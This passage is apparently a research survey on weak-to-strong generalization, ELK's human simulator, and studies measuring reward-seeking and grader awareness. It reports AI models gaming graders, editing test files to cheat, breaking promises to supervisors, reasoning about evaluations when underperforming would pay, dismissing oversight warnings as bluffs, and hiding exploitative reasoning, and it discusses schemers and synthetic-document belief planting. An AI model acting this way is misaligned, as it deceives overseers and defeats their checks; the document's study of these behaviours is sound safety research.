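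The comparison is imperfect because nobody had trained these models on mistaken labels for the task. It suggests that larger models had learned more human misconceptions, but not that training on such labels would teach them to repeat a misconception when they knew the truth.

People could also be harder to copy in some ways, because labelers make some random mistakes that no student model can predict. But a student could still learn the mistakes that most labelers share.

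### Had the students already seen the answers?

Pretraining leakage means that the pretraining text may already contain the knowledge an experiment tries to elicit. One of the language tasks asks simple science questions, and GPT-4's pretraining text very likely included similar questions and their answers. A superhuman model might instead work out things that nobody has written down, and Burns and colleagues think such knowledge could be harder to elicit.

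Several results suggest that the students had already learned something about the tasks in pretraining. On many language tasks, the largest models did about as well with five correct examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning on true labels. In chess, where pretraining had included records of games, some students trained by very weak supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same models did without fine-tuning.

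In reward modeling, extra training on the conversations without any preference labels raised performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 10–20%. But people or stronger models may have written some of the replies, so this training could also have leaked knowledge.

Burns and colleagues tested whether weak labels can draw out knowledge without this kind of leakage. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students used DINO, a method that learns to represent images without labels. AlexNet labeled 40,000 photographs. The researchers trained a linear classifier to predict those labels from DINO's representations, then tested it on another 10,000 photographs. AlexNet itself was right 56.6% of the time.

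| Student | Trained on AlexNet's labels | Trained on true labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO with a ResNet-50 network | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO with a ViT-B/8 network | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

So weak labels recovered about half of the gap even though DINO had never seen a category label in pretraining. This is good evidence against the claim that weak-to-strong generalization depends entirely on leaked answers. But it doesn't address imitation saliency, because DINO was no more likely to have learned AlexNet's mistakes than GPT-4 was to have learned a small model's. Object categories are also probably easy to find in a good representation of images, whereas a superhuman model's knowledge of a subtle flaw in a program might be much less prominent.

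In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 154 snapshots of one language model and 317 of another, saved at different points in pretraining. They trained each snapshot on a smaller model's judgments of which replies were more helpful or harmless. The earliest snapshots did not outperform the smaller model. Later ones did, but the improvement leveled off with further pretraining.

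The students' success correlated closely with how well a linear classifier could read the right judgment from a snapshot's internal activity before the weak training. The classifier's accuracy predicted success better than the snapshot's skill at predicting text did. The students were evidently drawing on something they had learned in pretraining, which could have been either a general concept of helpfulness or a memory of similar judgments.

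Yao and colleagues also give a mathematical model in which pretraining places the student near the truth and weak labels move it closer. Their bound on the remaining error includes the term 2*φ*²/*μ*², where *φ* is an upper limit on the supervisor's systematic bias and *μ* measures how strongly the task pulls the student toward the truth. Doubling *φ* quadruples this term. Good pretraining can help a student outperform its supervisor, but it doesn't remove the effect of the supervisor's systematic mistakes.

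### An honesty test in French

Christiano (2021) proposed a different kind of experiment in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*. It starts with a model that can predict both English and French text but has seen few translations. Researchers train the model to answer questions in English about French sentences. Christiano assumes that the trainers can look up grammar in a textbook and words in a dictionary, but cannot judge a sentence's tone.

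The model must know something about tone, because it uses tone to predict which words come next. The experiment tests whether it will report this knowledge after training on accurate answers about grammar and definitions only:

| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the knowledge to predict text | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Gives plausible answers | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Gives accurate answers | ✓ | ✓ | ? |

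A tick marks something the training selects for. Bilingual speakers then check the answers about tone, which the trainers in the story couldn't do. Christiano suggested comparing the model with another that was also trained on tone, since some subjects are harder than others.

He guessed that the experiment would fail without the middle row. The trainers can't tell whether an answer about tone is correct, but they can tell whether it is the right kind of answer. If they ask whether the writer is angry or sad and the model replies with the French for "angry", they can mark it down. If it says that a particular word suggests sadness, they can accept that as plausible without knowing whether it is true. They could also penalize a claimed tone that fits badly with the literal meaning.

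This training leaves two main possibilities: the model tells the truth about tone, or it has learned to make things up convincingly. Because it has to tell the truth about grammar and definitions, telling the truth about everything might be the easiest thing to learn.

Models usually generalize better from more varied examples, but Christiano wanted only three to five columns because he thought the real problem would also involve a few large jumps. The jumps would be between questions that people can answer quickly, those that take careful thought, those that take a very thorough analysis, and those that people never get right.

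He put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%. He didn't expect systems like GPT-3 to follow the instrumental policy of telling people what they want to hear, so he thought any failures would have more ordinary causes. If honesty generalized well, he would conclude that the instrumental policy was the main remaining reason for pessimism. A success in 2021 would therefore have shown little about human simulators. The experiment would be more informative with today's models, which are far more capable than GPT-3.

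His biggest concern about the analogy was a form of pretraining leakage. Human text contains many honest answers about French but little convincing nonsense about it, so pretraining may favor honesty in this case. He suggested training a model that plays StarCraft, but has read nothing about the game, to explain what is happening. Another variant would be to ask a Go-playing model questions such as whether a group of stones is alive or dead.

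Nobody appears to have published the French experiment or either of the game versions. Christiano also suggested holding out harder examples instead of a whole subject. Burns and colleagues did this with chess puzzles, fine-tuning models on correct answers to easy ones and then testing them on very hard ones. The models did about as well as they had with no fine-tuning, or slightly worse. But a model that misses a hard puzzle may simply not know the answer, whereas in the French experiment the model should already know something about tone.

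### Imitating experts who don't exist

A student that outperforms its supervisor may still be imitating someone else. Pretraining text contains the work of many experts, and a model that predicts it well can write as they do. Weak labels might then only need to show the student which kind of author to imitate. For example, a student trained on mediocre answers to science questions could identify them as attempts at good answers and respond as a competent scientist would.

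Demski (2025), in *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, inferred from this explanation that a student should do at most about as well as the best performance in its pretraining text, which in many fields is that of the best people, and that it should generalize only to the kinds of cases the text covers. If no expert has ever answered a question correctly, a method that works by choosing the right author to imitate has no such author to choose.

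This worry extends beyond weak-to-strong training. *Taking the Training Wheels Off* (2026) argues that current alignment methods succeed largely because good people already appear in the training text. In its example, a model learning from a class of 30 preschoolers could learn the kindest child's values, but that child's behavior covers too few situations to show how a good adult should act. A reader objected that a model could extend a good character's values and way of reasoning instead of copying particular actions. The author replied that this still means extrapolating far beyond anything the character faced.

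The explanation is plausible for language tasks, but it can't account for everything. DINO learned from images and had no expert labelers to imitate, yet it outperformed AlexNet. Demski also notes that language models give useful answers to questions nobody has asked before, so their design itself must give them some useful tendencies. He therefore thinks some generalization to superhuman performance is possible, but it would depend on the "alien" tendencies of neural networks, which researchers have less reason to trust.

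### When would a student copy its supervisor exactly?

A strong enough student might seem bound to become a perfect copy of its supervisor. Demski examined this idea using a Bayesian student, which moves probability toward whichever hypothesis best predicts its data. Suppose that for every hypothesis *j* in the weak model, the student has a hypothesis *k* that makes the same predictions:

*P*<sub>weak</sub>(*T* | *j*) = *P*<sub>strong</sub>(*T* | *k*) for every piece of text *T*

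This is not enough to guarantee copying, because the weak model's answers come from a mixture of hypotheses. In Demski's example, 90% of the weak model's answers are aligned (they do what the trainers want) and 10% are not. A student whose only hypotheses are "aligned" and "misaligned" will settle on "aligned", which fits the data better. To copy the supervisor, it also needs a hypothesis that predicts a 90–10 mixture. Demski compares this to running an old video game on a modern computer, which must be much more powerful than the original console to imitate it faithfully.

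As the gap grows, however, the student should eventually have the hypothesis it needs to copy its supervisor. Demski concluded that it would then learn to do so, at least with enough data.

A student model might need little data to learn that its labels reflect its supervisor's beliefs. Suppose it compares two explanations, that the labels are true or that they are what the supervisor believes, and under either one allows a 5% chance that a label differs from what the explanation predicts. The supervisor labels 100 yes-or-no questions and makes 10 mistakes, all of which the student could predict. Each mistake is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely under the second explanation, so together the ten favor it by a factor of 19¹⁰, or about six trillion. Even if the first explanation had started out a billion times more probable, the second would now be about 6,000 times more probable.

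EleutherAI offers a similar interpretation of its own results, in which the student starts out favoring the truth even though the weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rules of thumb. On this view, imitation saliency matters because a student that can't predict its supervisor's mistakes has no alternative to the truth as an explanation of the labels. A superhuman model that had learned to predict people would have that alternative from the start.

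*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) gives a related theorem for regression, in which models predict numbers. The student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the "misfit", the student's error in reproducing the supervisor's labels. If the supervisor's error is 5 and the misfit is 2, the student's error is at most 3. A student that reproduced the labels perfectly would have no misfit, so the theorem would not guarantee any improvement.

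Real training is not Bayesian, and Demski later conceded that his model probably understates the importance of gradient descent. Larger students have also copied less so far, not more. If that trend reverses, it may do so only with a wider gap between student and supervisor, more labels, or a supervisor whose mistakes are easier to predict. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* finds, in a theoretical analysis, that the number of weak labels still affects the result when the student has more features than its teacher.

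As a remedy, Demski proposes treating weak labels as limited evidence. Each new label would count for less than the one before, so their total influence would stay below a fixed amount. For example, if the first label counted for half of a full update, the next for a quarter and so on, even a million labels would add up to less than one full update. This could prevent copying, but Demski doesn't think it makes superhuman performance any more likely.

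### Why run the experiments anyway?

Experiments with weak models can still rule out methods, even though the analogy is imperfect. Both differences should make it easier for the student to surpass its supervisor in the experiments, so a method that fails there is unlikely to work for superhuman models. In reward modeling, ordinary training usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Burns and colleagues took this as evidence that training on human feedback would probably scale poorly without further work.

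Experiments with weak models can also make a useful method look like a failure. With small students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary training, but it did much better with large ones, so researchers who tested only small students might have discarded it.

This is a reason to test many sizes and look for trends. Burns and colleagues also set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks while they developed their methods, so the later results on them were a fairer test. Those results are good evidence that the methods work on a larger model, but not that they work when the supervisors are humans instead of models.

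Experiments can also test a doubtful assumption by changing it. Burns and colleagues, for example, made imitation trivial, and Yao and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining. Researchers can repeat such tests as models change without collecting new human labels, though Yao and colleagues needed months of computing for theirs.

Christiano would be skeptical of anyone who accepted that today's models fail tests like his French experiment but expected future models to generalize better and pass just because they were smarter. The model in that experiment already has the relevant knowledge, and only its reporting can fail.

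Even if every method worked, people supervising a superhuman model would still need a check more reliable than their ordinary judgments to tell whether it had generalized well, as EleutherAI points out.

### Closer analogies

Burns and colleagues suggest having third graders supervise the strongest available models. Adults know the right answers, and the models have read a lot of text by and about people, so this would test imitation saliency with real human mistakes. The test would be most informative if the researchers also counted how often the student model repeated the children's particular errors on new questions. Pretraining leakage would remain, because the pretraining text is full of adults' answers.

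Nobody appears to have published an experiment with child supervisors. The closest experiment is the blog-post task, in which people labeled examples for a model that could outperform them, but it didn't measure whether the model copied their mistakes.

Another experiment would make the student as familiar with its small supervisor as language models are with people. Demski points out that if GPT-4's pretraining text had included many answers from the small model that later supervised it, GPT-4 might easily have learned to mimic that model. Researchers could test this by giving one copy of a student extra pretraining on its supervisor's answers and another copy the same amount of unrelated text, then training both on the same weak labels. If the first copy repeated many more of the supervisor's mistakes, today's results would be a poor guide to models that have read so much human writing.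 This test would be more realistic than putting the supervisor's answer in the prompt, since the student would still have to predict that answer. No one appears to have published this experiment either.

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) calls for test cases in which the supervisor makes systematic errors that the student model is smart enough to exploit. It compares the model to a student with a less intelligent teacher, where the student may learn to give answers that earn high marks but that the student knows are flawed. Researchers who deliberately build such errors into the supervision can check whether a method removes them.

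Removing the experts from the pretraining text is harder. *Taking the Training Wheels Off* considers filtering out a particular virtue and then having trainers try to restore it without being told what is missing, but it doesn't identify a virtue that is easy enough to isolate. Helpfulness, for example, is hard to filter out because even textbooks and good code come from helpful people. Another proposal is to pretrain a model on as much bad behavior as possible and test how much of the damage later training can repair.

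The author also suggested starting from Talkie, a language model with no information about moral progress since 1930. One reader asked it about homosexuality and found that it readily agreed with any positive framing. The author replied that such agreement reveals little about a model's values, especially a small one's.

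## Is simulating the evaluator the same as gaming it?

A model can give the same wrong answer as its judges without trying to please them. Suppose a thief has swapped the diamond for a glass copy, and a guard who sees only the camera footage grades the reporter's answers. Three different models would answer that the diamond is safe.

A human simulator gives this answer because a person watching the footage would believe it. A reward-seeker and a schemer are both gaming the evaluator. They give this answer because they expect the guard to mark it correct. The reward-seeker would switch to any answer that it expected to score better. The schemer cares about the mark only because developers change or replace models that score badly, and it wants to keep or gain influence for later.

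Researchers have made similar distinctions under other names. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* lists Ajeya Cotra's "sycophant" and "schemer", and Joe Carlsmith's "terminal" and "instrumental" training-gamers. It adds that a classic reward-seeker wants a high reward on its current task, and that similar motives are at least as plausible but carry different risks.

Scheming is also called deceptive alignment. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* distinguishes it from a more ordinary kind of dishonesty with the example of a model that has repeatedly seen people make the same programming mistake. The model reproduces the bug even though, in some sense, it knows how to write the function correctly. A deceptively aligned model, by contrast, actively tries to look aligned because this serves some other goal.

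### Where the three come apart

The table below shows what each model would do, before any further training, when the diamond is gone and the model knows it.

| Situation | Human simulator | Reward-seeker | Schemer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guard also inspects the pedestal, and the model knows this | Still answers "safe" | Answers "gone" | Answers "gone" while a good score serves its plans |
| A program with a known flaw does the grading | Answers as before | Exploits the flaw | Exploits the flaw unless someone might notice |
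| The model believes nobody is grading | Answers as before | Has no score to pursue, so is hard to predict | Pursues its other goal |
| The model can alter the footage | Leaves it alone | Alters it if this raises the score | Alters it if this helps its plans |

The inspection exposes the human simulator only if the simulated person doesn't know the result. If the model fed the inspection report into its simulation along with the footage, it would answer "gone" like the others.

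*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of a model following a flawed grader. The model was a version of OpenAI's o3 saved partway through training. A user asked it for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model returned 4. A human simulator would have returned an odd number, because anyone reading the request would think that was the right answer. The researchers picked this example for illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

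It is harder to convince a model that nobody is grading it. A schemer that suspects a trap will behave as if someone were watching. A reward-seeker may guess that there is a hidden grader and try to please it, but a human simulator doesn't need to guess whether it is being graded.

A human simulator leaves the camera alone, but the vault still isn't safe because its search can choose a plan that tampers with the footage.

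A real model may not fit into just one column. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of tasks. A model might follow rules of thumb for pleasing users in ordinary conversation, but reason about graders when a programming task resembles the ones it trained on.

### Is the fault in the motive or the structure?

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that the human simulator is faulty because the reporter works out the answer itself instead of using what the predictor has already worked out. According to the paper, people often misunderstand the human simulator as a model that wants to look good.

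The post describes an AI with no predictor, trained only on questions that people have answered correctly. This AI might learn to figure out the answers or to predict what people think. According to the post, it would probably learn to figure out the answers, because predicting people adds an extra step. "Predict what humans think" is a short description, but the AI would still have to learn to reason as people do.

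If someone asks this AI a question far too hard for people, it will fail even if its motive is honest, because its training never gave it the ability to answer such questions.

The predictor is meant to supply the missing ability, because it learns from sensor data that people don't have to label. But if its concepts are hard to translate, it may be simpler for the reporter to reason directly from the predictor's inputs.

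The human simulator is one reporter that does this. Others could use concepts no human uses, answer every training question correctly and still fail on most harder questions. The post therefore calls "human simulator" a rather bad name. It recommends aiming for a reporter with the right structure, which reads the predictor, rather than one with the right objective.

This describes the SmartVault simulator well, since its calculation never refers to a score. But the argument is weaker when the labels contain mistakes. The post concedes that an AI is more likely to learn to predict people when their biases show in the data. Only a reporter that reproduces people's mistakes can match every label, so label errors favor human simulation specifically, rather than every reporter that ignores the predictor.

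A reporter could also consult the predictor and still be a human simulator, if it read off the predictor's forecast of what people will believe. The post acknowledges that this forecast could be easier to translate than the truth.

The post concludes that these reporters are unable, rather than unwilling, to answer hard questions. That is true of the reporter alone but not of the whole system, because the predictor has the information that the diamond is gone.

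### A policy that games whatever training measures

A model that follows Christiano's instrumental policy games whatever the training process measures, so it will adapt if developers stop rewarding agreement with people and start rewarding something else. A human simulator will keep predicting what people would believe until training changes it.

Christiano and colleagues describe the human simulator as a "myopic" way of playing the training game. It gives the most convincing answer to each question without checking whether its answers are consistent with each other. Judges who compared its answers about the ninth and tenth thefts in the earlier screen example might therefore become suspicious.

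If developers penalize such inconsistencies, a dishonest reporter has to find answers that pass every consistency check people can apply. Without information about which other cases the judges will compare, it may have to consider an enormous number of them. Answering honestly could then take less computation.

But Christiano and colleagues suspect that there is always some way to cheat, since otherwise the checks alone would be enough to establish the truth. They also suspect that cheating could be easy in some cases, though they call the argument for this far from conclusive. If they are right, developers who add checks to remove a human simulator might end up with a reporter that plans how to pass the checks, which is closer to gaming.

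In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano predicted that simple forms of the instrumental policy would appear much earlier than deceptive alignment. A model can learn to tell people what they want to hear without making long-term plans or understanding how training works. A deceptively aligned model needs a goal that extends beyond training, and it has to realize that scoring well now will serve that goal and work out what will score well. Christiano therefore expected researchers to be able to study the simple forms in some detail before they had any examples of deceptive alignment.

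This argument is strongest for models that reason poorly. Once a model can easily do the extra reasoning, almost any long-term goal gives it a reason to score well. Training could therefore produce a schemer by instilling any of many different goals, whereas a habit of telling people what they want to hear is one specific disposition.

According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current AIs routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test results into a program, training on the test set or downplaying problems, though this misalignment is still somewhat incoherent. Such score-seeking fits Christiano's prediction, but it doesn't by itself show whether a model seeks a high score for its own sake or for some later purpose.

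### Giving copies of a model opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research designed an experiment to measure reward-seeking. They gave copies of a model opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards and compared what the copies did. Observing the model's ordinary behavior doesn't work, because a reward-seeker and a model that does what its developers intend act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior.

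They didn't want to state these beliefs in the prompt. A capable model might not believe them, or might recognize the statement as a test and do what it thought the testers wanted. Instead they trained the model on synthetic documents, such as fake news articles, memos and academic papers, written as if the belief were true. The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Choose two authorities, such as the grader and the users, and a matter of programming style with no right answer. For example, a Python programmer can build a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension.
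2. Generate about 4,600 documents describing a grader that rewards comprehensions and another 4,600 describing users who prefer loops. The documents describe only these preferences, never how AI models behave, so the model has no behavior to imitate.
3. Train one copy of the model on these documents, and another on documents with the preferences reversed.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks.
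5. Subtract the rate at which the second copy uses comprehensions from the rate at which the first does.

In symbols, let *R* be the rate of comprehensions, *G* the grader, *U* the users, *f* a preference for comprehensions and ¬*f* a preference for loops. The gap is

*R*(*G<sub>f</sub>*, *U*<sub>¬*f*</sub>) − *R*(*G*<sub>¬*f*</sub>, *U<sub>f</sub>*)

If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. The gap would be negative for a model that followed the users instead, and zero for one that followed neither.

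A rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move, so the researchers mostly compare averages in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 73% is about as large as a rise from 90% to 96%.

The two authorities have to disagree. The researchers learned this from an earlier version that described only one authority's preference. They trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying European law required comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, so it used comprehensions. A model that serves its users could similarly infer that they want whatever the grader rewards.

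### What the experiment found

The main test used four saved versions, or checkpoints, of o3 from a training run that rewarded capabilities and included no safety training. The four authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. With six pairs of authorities, three style choices and two directions for each, the test needed 36 trained copies per checkpoint.

Across 14 programming evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favor grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whichever authority opposed it. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. This makes it unlikely that later checkpoints were just better at learning from the documents, since that should have widened the other gaps too. The growth was clear on short Python tasks, but the evidence was mixed on two of the other evaluations.

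The researchers then replaced programming style with a choice between honesty and finishing the task. In one evaluation, an agent needs a certain tool to finish, but can get access to it only by promising a supervisor never to use it. The rates at which the model broke this promise were:

| Belief from the documents | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task; leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
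| Grader rewards honesty; leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Gap | 16 points | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. So believing that the grader rewards finishing didn't make it much less honest, but believing the opposite made it far more honest. In a separate evaluation that gives the model an incentive to falsify regulatory reports, the gap was also small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

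To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified each version's target correctly. But on the other three evaluations, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers think this version hadn't learned its role well, because the original model already favored the grader.

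Redwood Research supplied a harder test with two models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by editing the files used to test their work. The documents mentioned none of these tricks. Even so, the average gap in the grader's favor on comprehensions was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

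These are good reasons to think the method measures something real and that this training run increased it. But the o3 results come from one run and mostly from short tasks, and the checkpoints had no safety training, so the results don't show how reward-seeking the released model was. The documents about one authority may also have been more persuasive than those about another, which could distort the size of a gap at any one checkpoint but wouldn't easily explain why the gap grew.

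A small gap is harder to interpret than a large one. The researchers had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, and models that could recall the planted beliefs when asked didn't always use them on a task. More capable models might also notice that the beliefs were planted.

The study also doesn't separate reward-seekers from schemers. Its definition covers any model that represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, whatever the reason. A model that values approval for its own sake and one that needs it for some later purpose could produce the same gap while a grader is present.

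### Could the same design detect a human simulator?

The current design probably couldn't detect a human simulator. A human simulator works out what a person would believe from the evidence, and learning what the grader rewards doesn't change that calculation. Its two copies would therefore give the same answers to factual questions, and the answers from two copies of an honest model would also match each other.

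Questions of style are no better for this purpose, because a model that copied whatever it expected users to approve of would look like one that serves users, and a model that copied the grader's verdicts would look like a reward-seeker.

Researchers could adapt the design by planting beliefs about what people would notice as well as about what earns a reward. Suppose the model knows that the diamond is gone and a fake has replaced it. The documents could describe three different worlds:

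| World described in the documents | Direct translator | Human simulator | Reward-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers spot the fake, and the grader follows their opinion | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| The fake fools viewers, and the grader follows their opinion | Gone | Safe | Safe |
| The fake fools viewers, but the grader inspects the pedestal | Gone | Safe | Gone |

Both dishonest models would switch from "gone" to "safe" when viewers can't spot the fake, which would distinguish them from the direct translator. Having the grader inspect the pedestal would then distinguish the human simulator from the reward-seeker. A schemer would probably answer like the reward-seeker as long as it wanted a good score.

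Højmark and colleagues didn't try this, though they expect their method to work for dispositions other than reward-seeking. The main difficulty would be that people's beliefs are evidence about the truth. A model that learns that most viewers think the diamond is safe might reasonably become less sure that it is gone, so the test needs facts the model knows firmly. A human simulator might also pass the test without being honest if it had learned a fixed way of judging footage that new documents don't affect.

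### Different faults need different remedies

Labels from someone who knows more than the viewers, such as an inspector who checks the pedestal, can penalize a human simulator. The simulator may only learn to simulate a better-informed person, as in the breaker's reply to the trusted operator, but its answers will change.

Promising to reward honesty or warning of surprise inspections would not change a human simulator's answers, because those answers don't depend on the consequences it expects. A reward-seeker would respond to both, but it might behave well only while it expected someone to check.

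Better grading therefore has a weakness against a reward-seeker, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward gets full marks and leaves training nothing to penalize. When the model does misbehave, training against the misbehavior may only teach it what graders reward in that setting. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary evidence from earlier work that alignment training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

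They also discuss inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that an unwanted behavior is acceptable. A model that exploits a flaw then isn't going against its instructions, so it has less reason to learn that reward matters more than what developers want. This helps somewhat, but it can still produce bad behavior in other situations. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study by the same researchers, recommends auditing checkpoints for reward-seeking during training, not only after deployment.

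A schemer could pass such audits if it recognized them, and even perfectly accurate grading might only give it a reason to wait. Christiano and colleagues still hoped that the techniques needed to defeat a human simulator would also help against schemers. In both cases, developers need a training method that selects an honest model over a dishonest one with the same score. The method has to depend on how the model produces its answers, because the answers are identical.

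## Does situational awareness make models more likely to model their graders?

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is, whether people are training, testing or using it, and how. In 2022 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, argued that this knowledge would lead capable models to "playing the training game". Such a model works out what its graders will reward and does that, even when it knows they wanted something else.

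Cotra imagined a company that uses human feedback to train one powerful model, Alex, on a wide range of tasks. The company wants Alex to be safe but takes only the obvious precautions. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. Alex learns that it is a machine learning model in training, and learns a great deal about the people who score it.
2. Those people make systematic mistakes, so predicting their reactions sometimes earns a higher score than being straightforward.
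3. Training reinforces whatever scores higher, so Alex comes to rely on predicting its graders.
4. The habit carries over to new tasks, including ones where a mistake would be much harder to undo.

She granted that the habit might do only modest harm during training, since students and employees also say what the people judging them want to hear. She mainly worried about what a model with this habit would do once it had real power.

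### From knowing to using

The claim about knowledge is the easiest to accept, because a capable model's training data includes a great deal about machine learning and how people judge things. Cotra compared her hypothetical model, Alex, to a literature student who knows how the professor's politics affect the grades. In 2022 she thought that existing models had too little situational awareness to play the training game, so experiments on them couldn't change her mind much. Models now have more situational awareness. Anthropic reports that the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 5 appears largely to distinguish tests from real use.

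But it has seen only modest effects on the model's behavior so far, and a model can know about its grader without using the knowledge. One skeptic argued to Cotra that a model wouldn't necessarily chase reward just because it understood how reward works. Neuroscientists know that stimulating the brain's reward circuits would be intensely rewarding, yet they don't wire up their own brains.

Cotra replied that her claim was about Alex's behavior and left its motives open. Alex is able to think about what would score well. If doing so raises its score, gradient descent will make it do so more often, whether it ends up wanting reward itself or something else that reward helps it get.

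This reply works only if the model sometimes tries the strategy and gains from it. Suppose it models its grader on one task in 1,000, and the benefit is large enough that each round of training raises the odds of this by 5%. It will model its grader on half its tasks after about 142 rounds, or after about 6,900 if the odds rise by only 0.1% a round. If it never models its grader, training has nothing to reinforce. The neuroscientists are in this position because they have never tried the electrode.

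Another skeptic argued that a model would learn reliable habits of pleasing people before it understood its situation. These habits would keep working, so thinking explicitly about reward would help only in rare cases, such as when an operator made an error. Cotra disagreed. She thought a model could do slightly better on almost any complicated task by not being completely frank, for example by playing down a small flaw or flattering the grader's politics.

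### How one model's reasoning changed

In March 2026 OpenAI published a study by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya on how a model's reasoning about graders changed during training. The model was o3, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They studied a part of its training that rewarded capabilities and came before any safety training.

The researchers looked for what they call metagaming. In a tabletop game, a player metagames by using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. A model metagames when it reasons about feedback or oversight outside the scenario in its prompt. This counts as metagaming even if the model is wrong about who is grading it or doesn't know whether it is in training, in a test or in real use.

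In one test, the prompt told the model not to use code for its calculations. The model considered using code anyway, decided that somebody might inspect what it had done, and followed the instruction. This was good behavior, but it depended on the model's belief that someone might check.

On alignment tests, the model reasoned that it was being tested for alignment in 2% of samples at first and 20.6% later, although this part of the training included no such tests. On capability tests, the rate stayed at zero. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the rise, because in a test that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning hardly changed.

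Another result bears directly on whether a model that knows it is being tested will use that knowledge. The researchers gave the model a set of questions and told it that this was an evaluation. In one version, its developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above a certain threshold, and in the other, they wouldn't deploy it if it scored below the threshold. Over the course of training, the model reasoned more and more about being evaluated, but only in the version that gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. Since both versions told the model that it was being tested, the increase can't have come from better detection of tests. Instead, the model became more likely to think about the test when that mattered to the outcome.

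More reasoning about graders didn't always change the model's behavior. In one test, the model fills in a private survey about upgrades it would like, then has to give a copy to a safety board that may refuse the upgrades. As this training went on, the model considered a wider range of things the test might reward, but it falsified the copy about as often at the end as at the start. The researchers also found no sign that the model had taken on a villainous personality, and it rarely succeeded in cheating on its training tasks.

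OpenAI then gave o3 safety training, with mixed results:

| Share of samples with metagaming | Before safety training | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Software task that is impossible to complete | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Questions on which a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Temptation to falsify records | 54.9% | 2.7% |

On the questions, the share of samples with misaligned actions also rose, from 1.7% to 10.8%. On the records test, it fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The drop may be a success, but OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for the right reasons or to leave its thoughts about graders out of its written reasoning.

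Metagaming was much rarer in ordinary use. The researchers confirmed it in about one in 10,000 internal company conversations with Codex, a coding tool, and in about three in 10,000 ChatGPT replies. These figures come from different models, so they can't be compared with each other or used to measure how much less often o3 metagamed outside tests. They also exclude any metagaming that a model didn't write down.

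### A hint about the reward

Researchers on the project also built a toy environment in which the instructions call for one answer and a hint about the reward favors another. The version of o3 from late in its capabilities training followed the hint more often than either the early version or the released model. When the researchers wrote the hint in a notoriously unreadable programming language, the late version still deciphered and followed it.

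To rule out confusion, they then told the model in increasingly emphatic terms that they did not want it to follow the hint and that doing so would be misaligned. The late version followed the hint less often but didn't stop. It also kept following the hint when they warned that people would review its reasoning whenever it did so. In some cases it reasoned that the warning was probably a bluff.

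This is better evidence that a model uses its knowledge of graders than a count of its thoughts about them, because the hint changed the answer. The situation is still unusual, since the clue to the reward was plainly visible. In the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, copies of the model instead learned about the grader from separate documents, and their behavior followed what they had learned. Together, these results make it hard to argue that o3 knew about graders late in this training but didn't use that knowledge.

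### Thoughts that models don't write down

A model's written reasoning may leave out some of what it takes into account. Anthropic looked for unspoken awareness of graders in the training transcripts of Claude Mythos Preview, and then in more depth in those of its successor, Claude Mythos 5. Researchers used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into short written descriptions. They applied it at 50 random points in the model's text in each training transcript, and another Claude model judged whether the descriptions showed awareness of a grader.

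They separated two kinds of awareness. In nominal awareness, the model only registers that its work will be graded. In exploitative awareness, it considers how the grader will interpret what it does. In one coding task, for example, the model found a finished solution among the project's files and drew on it, which the task did not forbid. In its written reasoning, the model presented the choice as ordinary engineering, while the tool described the model as thinking about how to make the choice look that way.

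The study covered coding tasks, which Anthropic had sorted by how likely a model was to exploit an AI grader. Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the findings puts awareness at about 24% of training episodes in the high-risk group, with 6% exploitative. Exploitative awareness hardly ever appeared in the low-risk group. Nominal and exploitative awareness both became more common during training, though nominal awareness grew more.

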